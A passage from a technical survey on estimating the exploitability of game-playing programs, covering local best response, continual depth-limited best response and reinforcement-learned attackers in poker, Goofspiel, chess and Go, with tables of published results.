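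The DeepStack team tried four combinations: fold and call in every round, the short list in the last two rounds, all 56 bets in the last two rounds, and all 56 bets in the second round only, followed by fold and call. They designed the fourth to look for mistakes in the part of the game where their program relied most on a neural network's estimates. An investigator who suspects a weakness in one round can test for it in the same way.

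### Querying the victim

A longer list of bets also requires more queries. Lisý and Bowling's upper limit is 1,326n + 1 times the computation of an ordinary hand, where n is the number of bets. That is 6,631 times for five bets and 74,257 times for 56.

LBR needs much less computing time against victims that solve the end of each hand during play. Such a program calculates its actions for every hand it could hold at once, so LBR doesn't need a separate query for each one. If this calculation takes up most of the victim's time, an evaluation with n bets needs about n + 1 times as much computing time as ordinary play, or 57 times as much with 56 bets. Lisý and Bowling consider the method practical for any victim that can play a hand within a few minutes on one machine, provided the investigator has a cluster of such machines.

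They ran their own tests in batches of 1,000 hands, 10 to 20 at a time on each 24-core machine. A batch took less than half an hour with fold and call, and up to eight hours with 56 bets. At eight hours per batch, one machine would need about two to three days for 100,000 hands. Reading the victims' large strategy files over the network caused much of the delay.

LBR needs extra queries against a victim that chooses at random how to interpret a bet. Suppose LBR bets three quarters of the pot, and the victim's strategy covers only half-pot and full-pot bets. The victim treats the bet as one or the other with equal probability. With a certain hand, it folds to a half-pot bet 20% of the time and to a full-pot bet 60% of the time, so its true chance of folding is 40%. A single query returns either 20% or 60%, so LBR has to average several to estimate the true chance.

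Errors in these averages make LBR a worse player, but the bound still holds if the victim's real action comes from a separate draw. If the victim interprets a bet in a certain way one time in 20, ten queries have a 60% chance of missing it. LBR might then rule out a hand that the victim holds, and lose chips.

The strategy that distinguishes every hand is so large that each query to it is slow. Lisý and Bowling used ten queries for each estimate with this strategy, so they had to play fewer hands. The margin of error was 224 mbb per hand, compared with 87 when the same strategy used a fixed rule to interpret bets.

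### Looking further ahead

Timbers and colleagues describe LBR as a shallow tree search with a poker-specific rule for estimating what happens after the search stops. An investigator could replace that rule or search further ahead, and the winnings would still be a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling kept the simple version because a longer search would take much more computation.

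Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, built an attacker that searches further ahead than LBR. It holds the victim's policy fixed for the next part of the game and finds the best reply within that part, using a value function to estimate what each hand would earn afterwards if both players followed an equilibrium. The attacker then plays and repeats the calculation for the following part. It can therefore plan to check now and bet later, as long as the bet falls within the part it is searching. It outperformed LBR in their poker experiments.

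This attacker can't plan for mistakes the victim makes beyond the point where the search stops, because its value function assumes that the victim will play perfectly from there. Milec and colleagues say that a value function trained for the particular victim would help, but training one takes a lot of computation.

LBR's showdown rule works only in poker, but the same kind of attacker can be built for other games with a different rule. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) does this for Pokémon VGC, a battle game where players choose moves simultaneously. At each decision, the attacker receives the victim's action probabilities and uses the victim's own table of estimated payoffs to pick the best reply. The attacker plays 256 games per test, and a win rate of 50% means it found nothing to exploit.

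One victim used decoupled UCT, a tree search for games with simultaneous moves. It performed about evenly against a set of fixed opponents, yet the attacker exploited it under every method of choosing moves from its search results. The attacker did best when the victim chose moves in proportion to how often its search had tried them, because the victim then played many moves that a best response could punish. The attacker copies the victim when selecting its team and replacing a defeated Pokémon, so the test can't detect mistakes in those decisions.

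## What local best response found in no-limit programs

Until 2016, researchers judged no-limit programs almost entirely by tournaments, as they had judged limit programs before 2011. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs finished within 24 mbb per hand of one another in head-to-head matches. When Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against two of the three, both programs lost thousands of mbb per hand.

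### Four competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs: Eric Jackson's Slumbot, Act1 by the team Unfold Poker, and the University of Alberta's Hyperborean entries from 2013 and 2014. All four play strategies computed from abstractions of the game that merge similar hands and allow only a few bet sizes.

In each setting, LBR played 50,000 deals twice, swapping seats the second time to reduce the effect of luck. Lisý and Bowling also averaged each result over all the hands the victim could have held after the same betting, instead of counting only its actual hand. These two steps narrowed the margins of error by about a fifth. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb per hand, with 95% margins of error. LBR checks or calls in rounds that are not listed.

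| Actions LBR considers | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | – |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| The victim's own bet sizes | Last two | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
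| 56 bets | All four | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | Last two | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Act1 lost the least of the four programs, 3,302 ± 122 mbb per hand in LBR's strongest setting. Lisý and Bowling therefore state with 97.5% confidence that every program they tested has an exploitability above 3,180 mbb per hand, the lower end of Act1's interval. The confidence is 97.5% because only one end of the 95% interval matters. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, less than a quarter of what each program would lose to a best response.

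As with the simple victims, the ranking depends on the settings. With 56 bets in all four rounds, LBR makes Act1 look by far the most exploitable of the four programs. But if we compare each program's largest bound across all the settings tested, Act1's is the smallest.

Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although its largest LBR lower bound on exploitability is 718 mbb higher than Act1's. The *DeepStack* paper cites this pair as evidence that match results are a poor guide to exploitability. It puts the gap at 1,300 mbb, which doesn't match its own table of LBR results. Both figures are differences between lower bounds, so neither proves that Act1 is less exploitable.

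Human players win far less than this. In 2015, a team of professionals beat Claudico, another program built on a smaller game, by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands, which one report called a huge margin. None of these studies measured Claudico with LBR, but if it was as exploitable as Act1, the professionals won less than 3% of what a best response would have won.

### Merged hands or missing bet sizes

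The row for the victim's own bet sizes helps locate the mistakes, because there the victim never meets an unfamiliar bet. Lisý and Bowling say that recent competition programs generally come close to solving their smaller games. If so, almost all of the 4,743 and 4,789 mbb that LBR won came from how the designers had merged hands.

Adding bets from outside the smaller game raised LBR's winnings by 319 against the 2013 version, but not against the 2014 version. Lisý and Bowling didn't know the exact bet sizes in Slumbot and Act1, but programs of this kind almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets. Using only those two bets, LBR won 4,020 from Slumbot and 2,597 from Act1, so merged hands probably account for most of its winnings against these programs too.

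A victim that merges hands loses money because it has to play every hand in a group the same way. If a group contains both strong and mediocre hands, the victim can't call a large bet with the strong ones and fold the rest. LBR computes the exact mix of hands the victim may hold, so it can bet when the mix favours it. The amounts at stake probably explain why the losses are so much larger than in limit hold'em, where the 2010 programs had exploitabilities of 135 to 422. LBR won four to eight times as much when it could make pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds as when it could only fold or call.

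Lisý and Bowling conclude that merged hands cause considerably more of the exploitability LBR found than missing bet sizes do. Their conclusion is a fair reading of the Hyperborean results, but those results don't show that the programs handle unfamiliar bets well. Giving LBR extra bets can lead it to a worse choice, so its winnings may stay flat even when the victim responds badly to those bets.

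### A program that beat LBR and was still exploitable

Lisý and Bowling's fifth test program, Full Cards, shows how much more exploitable a program can become when its strategy includes few bet sizes. It distinguishes every hand, but its strategy covers only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Even with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200, it took about 14 CPU-years to solve and takes up almost 2 terabytes, according to *DeepStack*.

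| Attacker | Actions it considers | Winnings from Full Cards (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| LBR | Fold, call | −424 ± 37 |
| LBR, last two rounds | Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | −536 ± 87 |
| Exact best response | Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | 90 |
| LBR, all four rounds | 56 bets | 1,607 ± 76 |
| LBR, last two rounds | 56 bets | 2,403 ± 87 |

With the same four actions, LBR lost 536 mbb per hand and an exact best response won 90. LBR fell 626 mbb per hand short of the best possible result, mainly because it assumes that nobody will bet again. A loss by LBR gives no useful bound on exploitability, so the first two rows alone don't show that Full Cards is almost unbeatable.

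The exact figure of 90 also covers only opponents who use the same two bet sizes, so it doesn't measure the program's exploitability in real play. LBR won far more, 1,849, when it could use five sizes: the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and each player has 90 left. The program has a strategy against bets of 10 and 90. It folds to a bet of 10 50% of the time and to a bet of 90 90% of the time, just often enough that a bluff of either size breaks even. Now the attacker bets 30. The program should fold 75% of the time.

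- If the program treats the bet as 90, it folds too often. A bluff earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 chips.
- If it treats the bet as 10, it calls too often. An attacker with an unbeatable hand earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 chips, compared with 17.5 against the right response.

If the program chose between the two interpretations with equal probability, it would fold 70% of the time, close to the correct 75%. When Lisý and Bowling had Full Cards choose between interpretations at random, LBR's winnings fell from 2,403 to 1,981 ± 224, so most of the program's losses remained.

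A designer with limited memory has to choose between merging hands and leaving out bets, and LBR exploited both kinds of program for more than 2,000 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling expected that closely approximating equilibrium in full no-limit hold'em would require a substantially different approach.

### DeepStack

DeepStack, which appeared soon afterwards, doesn't store a complete strategy. Each time it has to act, it solves the part of the game just ahead, starting from the actual cards and bets. Where that calculation stops, a neural network estimates what each possible hand is worth. DeepStack therefore doesn't have to treat an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one, and it groups hands only to estimate values further ahead, not to choose its own action.

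The table compares LBR's winnings from DeepStack with those from Full Cards and from three competition programs: Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1. All figures are in mbb per hand.

| LBR setting | Competition programs | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call in every round | 407 to 721 | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in, last two rounds | 2,597 to 4,020 | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
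| 56 bets, last two rounds | 3,302 to 4,675 | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets in the second round, then fold and call | 847 to 1,227 | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting, and none of the intervals includes zero. LBR also played versions of DeepStack that could choose from different bet sizes. It lost 479 ± 216 to a version with only pot-sized and all-in bets, and 406 ± 218 to one with more sizes than usual. With 10,000 hands per version, the margins of error are too wide to rank the versions.

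In the first two rows, DeepStack's results look much like those of Full Cards, which is exploitable for at least 2,403, so we could learn almost nothing from those rows alone. The third row is the most informative because LBR's 56 bets, which exposed Full Cards, won nothing from DeepStack. DeepStack is therefore unlikely to make the large, easily found mistakes of the earlier programs. The fourth row supports the same conclusion for the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its network.

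The DeepStack paper similarly concludes only that either the program is substantially less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search than LBR. It adds that the results don't prove the program flawless. The paper's summary goes further and says the method is shown to produce strategies that are harder to exploit than earlier ones. The LBR results make this plausible but can't prove it, because they put no upper limit on what a better attacker could win.

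The paper's theory doesn't supply an upper limit for the finished program either. It proves that the exploitability of the method is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε bounds the error in the network's estimates, T is the number of solving iterations per decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the proof assumes that the program considers every legal bet. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few, and the team acknowledges that this voids the guarantee.

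### LBR and later programs

LBR also lost to a later no-limit program, described in *OpenHoldem*, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained by reinforcement learning for three days on a server with eight GPUs. LBR lost more than 335 mbb per hand over 40,000 hands. Li and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the program flawless but does demonstrate that it aims for and plays a strategy with low exploitability. That doesn't follow, because LBR lost 536 mbb per hand to Full Cards when allowed one set of bets and won 2,403 when allowed another. The passage reporting the *OpenHoldem* test doesn't say which bets LBR could use.

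The OpenHoldem team also built its own version of DeepStack and played it against Slumbot. This version lost 224 mbb per hand when it ran 500 solving iterations per decision and won 93 mbb per hand when it ran 1,000. The LBR scores in the *DeepStack* paper therefore apply to the program as its designers ran it, and a copy that uses less computation may be much weaker.

How much LBR loses depends partly on how poorly its assumptions fit each program, so when LBR loses to every program in a comparison, its scores can't rank the programs by exploitability.

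One alternative is to test a program's method in a smaller game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) used no-limit flop hold'em, a shorter form of the game, to measure the exploitability of two ways of responding to a bet outside the precomputed strategy. One method treated the bet at random as one of the nearby bets in the strategy, and the other searched ahead during play. The search let the opponent choose among several ways of playing on after the point where it stopped. With only one way available, the search was more exploitable than the random method, but it became steadily less exploitable as more were added. These results help in choosing between methods, but they don't establish how exploitable a program is in full hold'em.

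### Continual depth-limited best response

A stronger attacker can find mistakes that LBR misses in the full game. Milec and colleagues call theirs, which searches one part of the game at a time, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR). Each time it moves on to a new part, it keeps its earlier decisions fixed. Its value function, which takes the place of LBR's assumption that nobody will bet again, matters most against strong victims. Milec and colleagues prove that

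CDBR's expected winnings ≥ value of the game − Nε_R − Mε_V

where N is the number of parts it solves and ε_R is how far each solution may be from the best one. M is the number of information sets at the depth limits, and ε_V bounds the error in the value function. If the value function and the solutions are exact, the last two terms disappear and CDBR can't do worse than the value of the game.

The proof compares CDBR with an equilibrium strategy. In the first part of the game, an attacker following an equilibrium would earn at least the value of the game. CDBR picks the policy that earns the most, so it does at least as well. The estimates beyond that part assume a victim that plays perfectly, so a real victim can only do the same or worse against a perfect attacker. The same argument applies each time the attacker moves to the next part.

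Milec and colleagues compared LBR and CDBR in Leduc, using victims at different stages of training by counterfactual regret minimization. LBR won nothing from a victim trained for 34 iterations and did worse as training continued. With an exact value function, CDBR's result never fell below zero. CDBR did about as well as LBR when it looked only one action ahead, and better than LBR as the depth increased.

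They also measured what fraction of a best response's winnings each attacker took from a victim that acts completely at random.

| Attacker | Leduc | Goofspiel with six cards |
|---|---|---|
| CDBR, one action ahead | 74.4% | 90.7% |
| CDBR, three actions ahead | 96% | 100% |
| CDBR, five actions ahead | 97.1% | 100% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 98% | 97% |
| Best equilibrium strategy against this victim | 32.6% | 45.9% |

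These fractions may not carry over to stronger victims, whose mistakes are rarer and harder to find. A deeper search also does not always help CDBR, because it can lead CDBR to exploit an early mistake and miss a larger one, as extra bets can for LBR. It is therefore worth trying several depths.

In full no-limit hold'em, Milec and colleagues tested the attackers against a newer Slumbot strategy supplied by Jackson. The attackers could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. LBR won 1,388 ± 150 mbb per hand, and CDBR won 1,774 ± 137. Timbers and colleagues' trained attacker had won 1,259 against the same strategy with the same four actions. Timbers and colleagues gave no margin of error, but Milec and colleagues consider CDBR's lead over the trained attacker significant if that attacker's test covered more than 50,000 hands.

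CDBR's bound is still more than twice the loss from folding every hand, and 386 mbb higher than LBR's bound on the same victim. The older Slumbot lost 4,020 mbb to LBR, so the new strategy may be much less exploitable, but comparing lower bounds can't settle this. Making LBR wait until the last two rounds no longer helped it against the new strategy, and neither LBR nor CDBR could use unfamiliar bet sizes.

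### How researchers evaluate no-limit programs now

Most of the recent work relies on matches again. The annual competition ended in 2018, and *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes its replacement, a public interface to Slumbot, which had won the last competition. Jackson released the interface in 2021 so that anyone could test a program against Slumbot. Matches against top professionals are expensive, and they have to be long to separate skill from luck.

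Researchers can shorten matches with AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from each result. It uses estimates of what each hand is worth to calculate the luck in each deal and in each random choice by a player whose policy is known, then subtracts that luck from the result. The corrections average zero, so they don't favour either player. When DeepStack played 44,852 hands against professionals, AIVAT cut the margin of error from 220 to 40 mbb, a reduction that would otherwise have taken about 30 times as many hands. The gain depends on the quality of the estimates. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85% in DeepStack's matches, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports a 68% reduction for a simpler program playing against itself.

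Without such corrections, even a very long match can be inconclusive. The program in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* played 900,000 hands against Slumbot and won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb per hand, so the match doesn't show which of the two is better.

Some tests of language models are far shorter. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot. The small model Qwen3-4B averaged +1.5 big blinds per hand and GPT-5 averaged −0.7. The professionals who completed 3,000 hands against DeepStack had uncorrected margins of error of 575 to 1,019 mbb per hand, which would be about 3 to 6 big blinds per hand over 100 hands. Luck could therefore easily explain the difference between the two models.

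A match may also test a different policy from the one the researchers care about. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes a language model for three-player tournaments, which have shorter stacks than the two-player game Slumbot plays. For a match against Slumbot, the researchers used a version of the model from before its final stage of training and replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones.

*PokerSkill* (2026) reports longer, AIVAT-corrected matches between language models and GTO Wizard, a program that beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. PokerSkill gives a model expert poker knowledge but no solver. GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard by 132 ± 25 mbb per hand without PokerSkill and by 57 ± 21 with it. Claude Opus 4.6's loss fell from 204 ± 44 to 80 ± 29.

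These are good results for match play, and the gain from PokerSkill is clear. But they are only weak lower bounds on exploitability, because GTO Wizard isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent. It won 194 from Slumbot, while CDBR won 1,774 from a Slumbot strategy, though perhaps not the same version. A language model that loses 57 to GTO Wizard could lose far more to an attacker built to beat it.

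Even with one bet size, running LBR against a language model could take up to 1,327 times as much computation as ordinary play, and more if the model outputs only its chosen action.

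## Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Local best response (LBR) values a poker hand by assuming that nobody will bet again, a shortcut that has no equivalent in most other games. A more general approach is to train a neural network, the attacker, to beat the victim by playing against it. This takes far more computing than LBR, and the attacker may fail to learn, but the method can be used in any game that a program can play many times.

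### Why a fixed victim makes the problem easier

A frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, so training the attacker is a single-agent problem. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed for such problems. In self-play, by contrast, the opponent changes as the agent learns.

Against the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock, for example, an attacker could try each move 100 times and keep the one with the highest average score. Paper, the best response, would average higher than rock about 99% of the time. If the victim were also learning, the averages would soon be out of date.

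The same reasoning applies when information is hidden, except that the attacker has to base each choice on everything it has observed so far. In the Kuhn poker example, the victim always bets the king and bets the jack a quarter of the time. An attacker holding the queen can't see the victim's card, but over many games the victim will have the king in 80% of the hands it bets. Calling therefore loses 1.2 on average, while folding loses 1. An attacker that tries both often enough will learn to fold without calculating the 80%.

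The attacker also has less to learn than a good all-round player. The victim doesn't adapt to the attacker, so the attacker doesn't need to randomise or protect itself against other opponents. For example, the attackers that beat KataGo lose to amateurs.

Freezing the victim gives the attacker a problem that standard algorithms can in principle solve, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker will find the best response.

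### Approximate best response, step by step

Approximate best response (ABR), the method of Timbers and colleagues (2022), combines a trained network with a search algorithm called information set Monte Carlo tree search best response (ISMCTS-BR). It follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. Given what the attacker can see of a position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for each action a and an estimate v of the attacker's final payoff.

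When the attacker has to act at information set s, it runs a number of simulations:

1. Sample a complete state h, including the victim's hidden information, from the states that fit what the attacker has seen. The probability of each comes from Bayes' rule:

   Pr(h | s) = g(h) · r(h) / Σₖ g(k) · r(k)

Here g is the probability of the chance events that lead to the state, r is the victim's reach probability, and the sum covers every state in s.

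2. Play forward from h. On the victim's turn, draw an action from the victim's real policy. On the attacker's turn, choose the action with the highest value of

   Q(a) + C · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of action a in earlier simulations, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all actions. The second term favours actions that the network gives a high probability or that the search has rarely tried, and C sets the weight of this term.

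3. Stop at the end of the game or at the first position that isn't yet in the search tree. In the first case, take the actual payoff. In the second, add the position to the tree and use the network's estimate v.

4. Update the averages for each of the attacker's actions along the way. The tree keeps one set of averages per information set, so states that the attacker can't tell apart share them.

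After the last simulation, the attacker chooses its move according to q(a), the share of simulations that tried action a.

The loop in the published pseudocode continues while the state is non-terminal *or* missing from the tree, so an implementation that follows it literally would run past the end of the game.

Sharing the averages in step 4 prevents the attacker from choosing separately against each hidden card.

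The training data come from complete games against the victim. For each decision, the program stores the search's shares q and the final payoff z, then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ q(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term moves the payoff estimate towards the result of the game. The second moves the action probabilities towards the choices the search made, which are usually better than the network's own. The third discourages large weights, and c sets how strongly. A better network then gives the next search a better starting point.

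#### Why the exact probabilities matter

Earlier versions of this kind of search don't sample hidden states with the correct probabilities. They work well enough against basic opponents, but Timbers and colleagues point out they don't converge to the exact best response, no matter how long they run.

In the Kuhn example, suppose the search dealt the victim a jack or a king with equal probability after every bet. Calling with the queen would then seem to break even, so the attacker would call and lose 1.2 per game instead of folding and losing 1. More simulations would only bring the estimate closer to this wrong value.

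The calculation is easy in hold'em, where the list of possible hands is short, but not in every game. In the bidding game Goofspiel, each player secretly plays one card per round. If the players learn only who won each round, a victim that starts with 13 cards could have played up to 1.2 million different sequences after six rounds, and up to 6.2 billion after all 13. The results of the rounds rule out some of these sequences, but the list can still be too long to store. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a learned model could replace the exact calculation in such games, but they leave this to future work.

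#### Victims that are slow or give only actions

Step 2 queries the victim's policy many times per move, which is impractical if the victim runs a long search of its own. In that case, an investigator can train a second network to imitate the victim and query that network instead. If the victim returns only an action, the investigator can use the same kind of network or query the victim repeatedly and count how often it returns each action.

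As with LBR, a poor estimate weakens the attacker but doesn't invalidate the bound. Timbers and colleagues relied on this when they attacked AlphaZero-style Go programs. Their attacker predicted the victim's replies from its network alone, although the victim ran 800 simulations per move.

### Attackers without search

A simpler attacker is a network that goes straight from what it has observed to an action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training one, plays a batch of games and works out how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. Call this A, and let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO changes the network to increase the average of

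min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A)

where clip keeps the ratio within a narrow range around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Actions that did well become more likely, and the algorithm gets no credit for pushing their probabilities beyond that range in one update.

An attacker of this kind needs only the victim's actions. It doesn't have to calculate what the victim may be holding, because the games produce hidden cards with the right frequencies. But it can't look ahead during play, so the network has to encode its whole strategy. *OpenHoldem*, the no-limit toolkit from Li and colleagues, includes a deep-learning best response alongside LBR.

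*NashDreamer*, from September 2026, gives a recent example of a PPO protocol. NashDreamer is a training method in which agents learn partly from games generated by a learned model of the rules. It aims to reach low exploitability after fewer real games, so the team needed to compare many partly trained agents. They could calculate exact NashConv for the smaller games, but not for 13-card Goofspiel or for Battleship on a 5×5 board. There they used the following procedure:

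1. Freeze the victim at a checkpoint.
2. For one seat, train ten PPO attackers that differ only in their random seed, each for 3,000 gradient steps.
3. Play 100,000 games with each finished attacker and keep the highest average payoff.
4. Repeat for the other seat and add the two figures, which gives a lower bound on NashConv.

Taking the highest of ten averages slightly favours lucky attackers, but each average covers 100,000 games, so luck has little effect. The team applied the procedure to five training methods in two games, with ten victims per method and three checkpoints per victim. This took about 6,000 attackers, which would be infeasible with a method that needs as much compute as ABR. The table shows the results for the last checkpoint, averaged over the ten victims, with a margin of two standard deviations.

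| Training method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 1.022 ± 0.150 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.763 ± 0.075 | 0.817 ± 0.161 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 1.155 ± 0.183 |
| R-NaD with replay of old games | 0.499 ± 0.074 | 1.223 ± 0.120 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 1.169 ± 0.256 |

The paper warns that these figures can be compared only with others from the same attack budget, not with the exact figures for its smaller games. Even at the same budget, one victim can look less exploitable than another just because attackers take longer to learn to exploit it. Suppose two victims have the same true exploitability, but one makes a crude mistake and the other makes many subtle ones. After 3,000 steps, the attackers may have found all of the first victim's weakness and only half of the second's.

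A real difference in exploitability seems the more likely explanation for large gaps, such as 0.168 against 0.732 in Goofspiel, but a longer attack could easily change the size of the gap. In matches between the trained Goofspiel agents, the NashDreamer versions did no better than the ordinary ones. The team considers the attack results more reliable, because a match tests strength against one particular opponent.

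#### Catching an attacker that has failed

The victim's own policy can be used to check a trained attacker. An agent trained by self-play has a policy for both seats, so its policy for the attacker's seat is a legal opponent. If the trained attacker earns less against the victim than that policy does, the attacker's training has failed, and the investigator should flag the result. The score of the victim's own policy in the attacker's seat is then the better lower bound on what a best response would earn.

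Each seat is worth checking separately. Suppose the first player wins 0.2 per game when the victim plays itself, so the second player loses 0.2. A trained attacker earns 0.5 in the first seat but −0.4 in the second. The attacker did worse in the second seat than a copy of the victim would have, even though the total of 0.1 makes the attack look successful and the victim nearly unexploitable. Replacing the −0.4 with −0.2 raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.3.

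The victim's scores against itself add up to zero across the two seats. A negative estimate of NashConv therefore means that at least one attacker has failed.

### Tests against known answers

Researchers usually estimate how close a trained attacker comes to a best response by running the same training method on games or victims for which the exact best response is known.

In their 2020 preprint, Timbers and colleagues tested ABR with neural networks in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where it recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact NashConv. It recovered only 69% against a hold'em player that always calls, even though such a player is about as simple as a victim can be.

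The preprint labels that last result as limit hold'em in the table's caption but as no-limit in the text. It must be limit hold'em, because the table gives the always-call player a NashConv of 2.33 big blinds, which is twice its known exploitability of 1.163 in limit and far below the 50 or so in no-limit.

The version published in 2022 reports much better results. Its figures for limit hold'em are below, in mbb per hand summed over the two seats.

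| Victim | Exact NashConv | ABR | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Acts at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

ABR now recovered 97% of the exact figure against the player that always calls. LBR did slightly better there because it assumes that nobody will bet again, and this victim never bets. Against random play, where that assumption is badly wrong, ABR recovered 90% and LBR only 65%. Among the other simple victims, ABR did worst against one that always raises, recovering 89%.

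The results were similar in no-limit hold'em. ABR won 49.7 big blinds per hand from the player that always calls, against 49.0 for LBR's best setting. It won 47.9 from a player that calls or raises at random, almost twice LBR's best result of 24.4.

Timbers and colleagues also tested ABR on victims that take their cards into account. They ran CFR+, the algorithm behind Cepheus, for only ten iterations, so the strategies were sensible but still exploitable. In three small versions of Goofspiel and four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard, ABR recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv. They report that ABR also came close to the exact value when CFR+ ran for longer, though a small absolute error becomes a large percentage as exploitability approaches zero.

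A trained attacker is not a sensible choice for measuring exploitability in a small game. In Leduc, according to the preprint, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute and ABR takes 150 seconds, about five million times as long. Small games are useful for catching bugs and checking whether the attacker can learn. Timbers and colleagues say the simple poker victims were particularly helpful in developing ABR because they cover a range of behaviour in games of different sizes and mostly have known answers.

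#### Good validation scores may not carry over

It is harder to tell how far these percentages apply to strong victims. ABR won 1,259 mbb per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot's 2016 strategy, but Timbers and colleagues could compare this only with LBR's published results against the original. They concluded that LBR's best scores depended on tuning by people who knew poker, and that ABR could find a substantial weakness without such tuning.

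However, LBR and CDBR later won more against the same reconstruction with the same four actions. CDBR's 1,774 is only a lower bound on what a best response restricted to those actions would have won, so ABR won at most about 71% of that amount. Sampling error makes the percentage approximate, but it is well below the 95% or more that ABR usually reached in validation. Dividing ABR's winnings by 0.95 to correct for its usual shortfall would have given about 1,325, less than the 1,388 that LBR won.

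#### Learning speed as a second measurement

A trained attacker also produces a learning curve, which an exact calculation doesn't. Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies in Leduc, one that always folds and one produced by seven iterations of CFR+. The exact exploitabilities of the two strategies are almost the same, at 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ strategy.

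How fast an attacker learns helps show how hard a weakness is to find, and two equally exploitable victims can look different under a short attack. An investigator who stopped both runs early would have ranked the always-fold player as more exploitable. Learning speed also depends on the attacker's algorithm, so learning curves are comparable only if the attackers have the same settings.

### Chess and Go

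The preprint and the published paper report different experiments on victims too large for an exact answer.

The clearest case of a failed attacker is ABR, which could not exploit the later chess checkpoints in the preprint. Yet the network, playing without search, lost to the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. Stockfish had not trained against this victim and had no access to its policy, but its result gave a better lower bound on exploitability than anything ABR produced against the later checkpoints. An investigator should therefore run existing opponents alongside the trained attacker, since they take little effort to run and any win shows that the victim is beatable.

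In the preprint's Go experiment, ABR won through the computer scoring rules, so its wins weren't evidence that the victim misjudged fights or territory.

In the published paper, Timbers and colleagues attack two Go programs trained in the style of AlphaZero. One learned to predict the final result of each game. The other, called TD25, learned from its own estimate of the position 25 moves later. TD25 was clearly stronger in matches, winning 76.75% of games. But when each program ran 800 simulations per move, the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against TD25 and 20% against the other program. They conclude that the weaker player is less exploitable, and that a developer who looked only at match results might deploy the more vulnerable program.

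The warning is reasonable, but these win rates are weak evidence for it. Both attackers lose overall, so neither gives a useful lower bound on exploitability. The results do show that TD25 was easier to attack with that training run.

The win rate then rose a great deal when the attacker started training against a victim that ran one simulation per move, rather than 800. The attacker continued from the same weights against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations. The paper reports "results around 90%" but doesn't state how many simulations the victim was running at that point. Wang and colleagues read its graph more precisely, as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

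The lower figure is comparable with the earlier attack because the victim searches just as much in both. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 65% win rate averages 0.3 per game, so the staged attack does give a useful bound at full strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with 800 visits, this victim plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. Without the staged training, the same attack method would have made such a program look safe.

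### Choices that decide whether training succeeds

The Go results show that a lower bound can depend heavily on decisions unrelated to the victim. Four of these decisions matter in almost every trained attack.

#### Starting weights

An attacker that starts with random weights explores widely but loses nearly every game at first. If the investigator has access to the victim's weights, the attacker can start with a copy of them and play competently from the beginning. In a game that favors neither side, it would win about half its games immediately, and each change to its play would have a visible effect.

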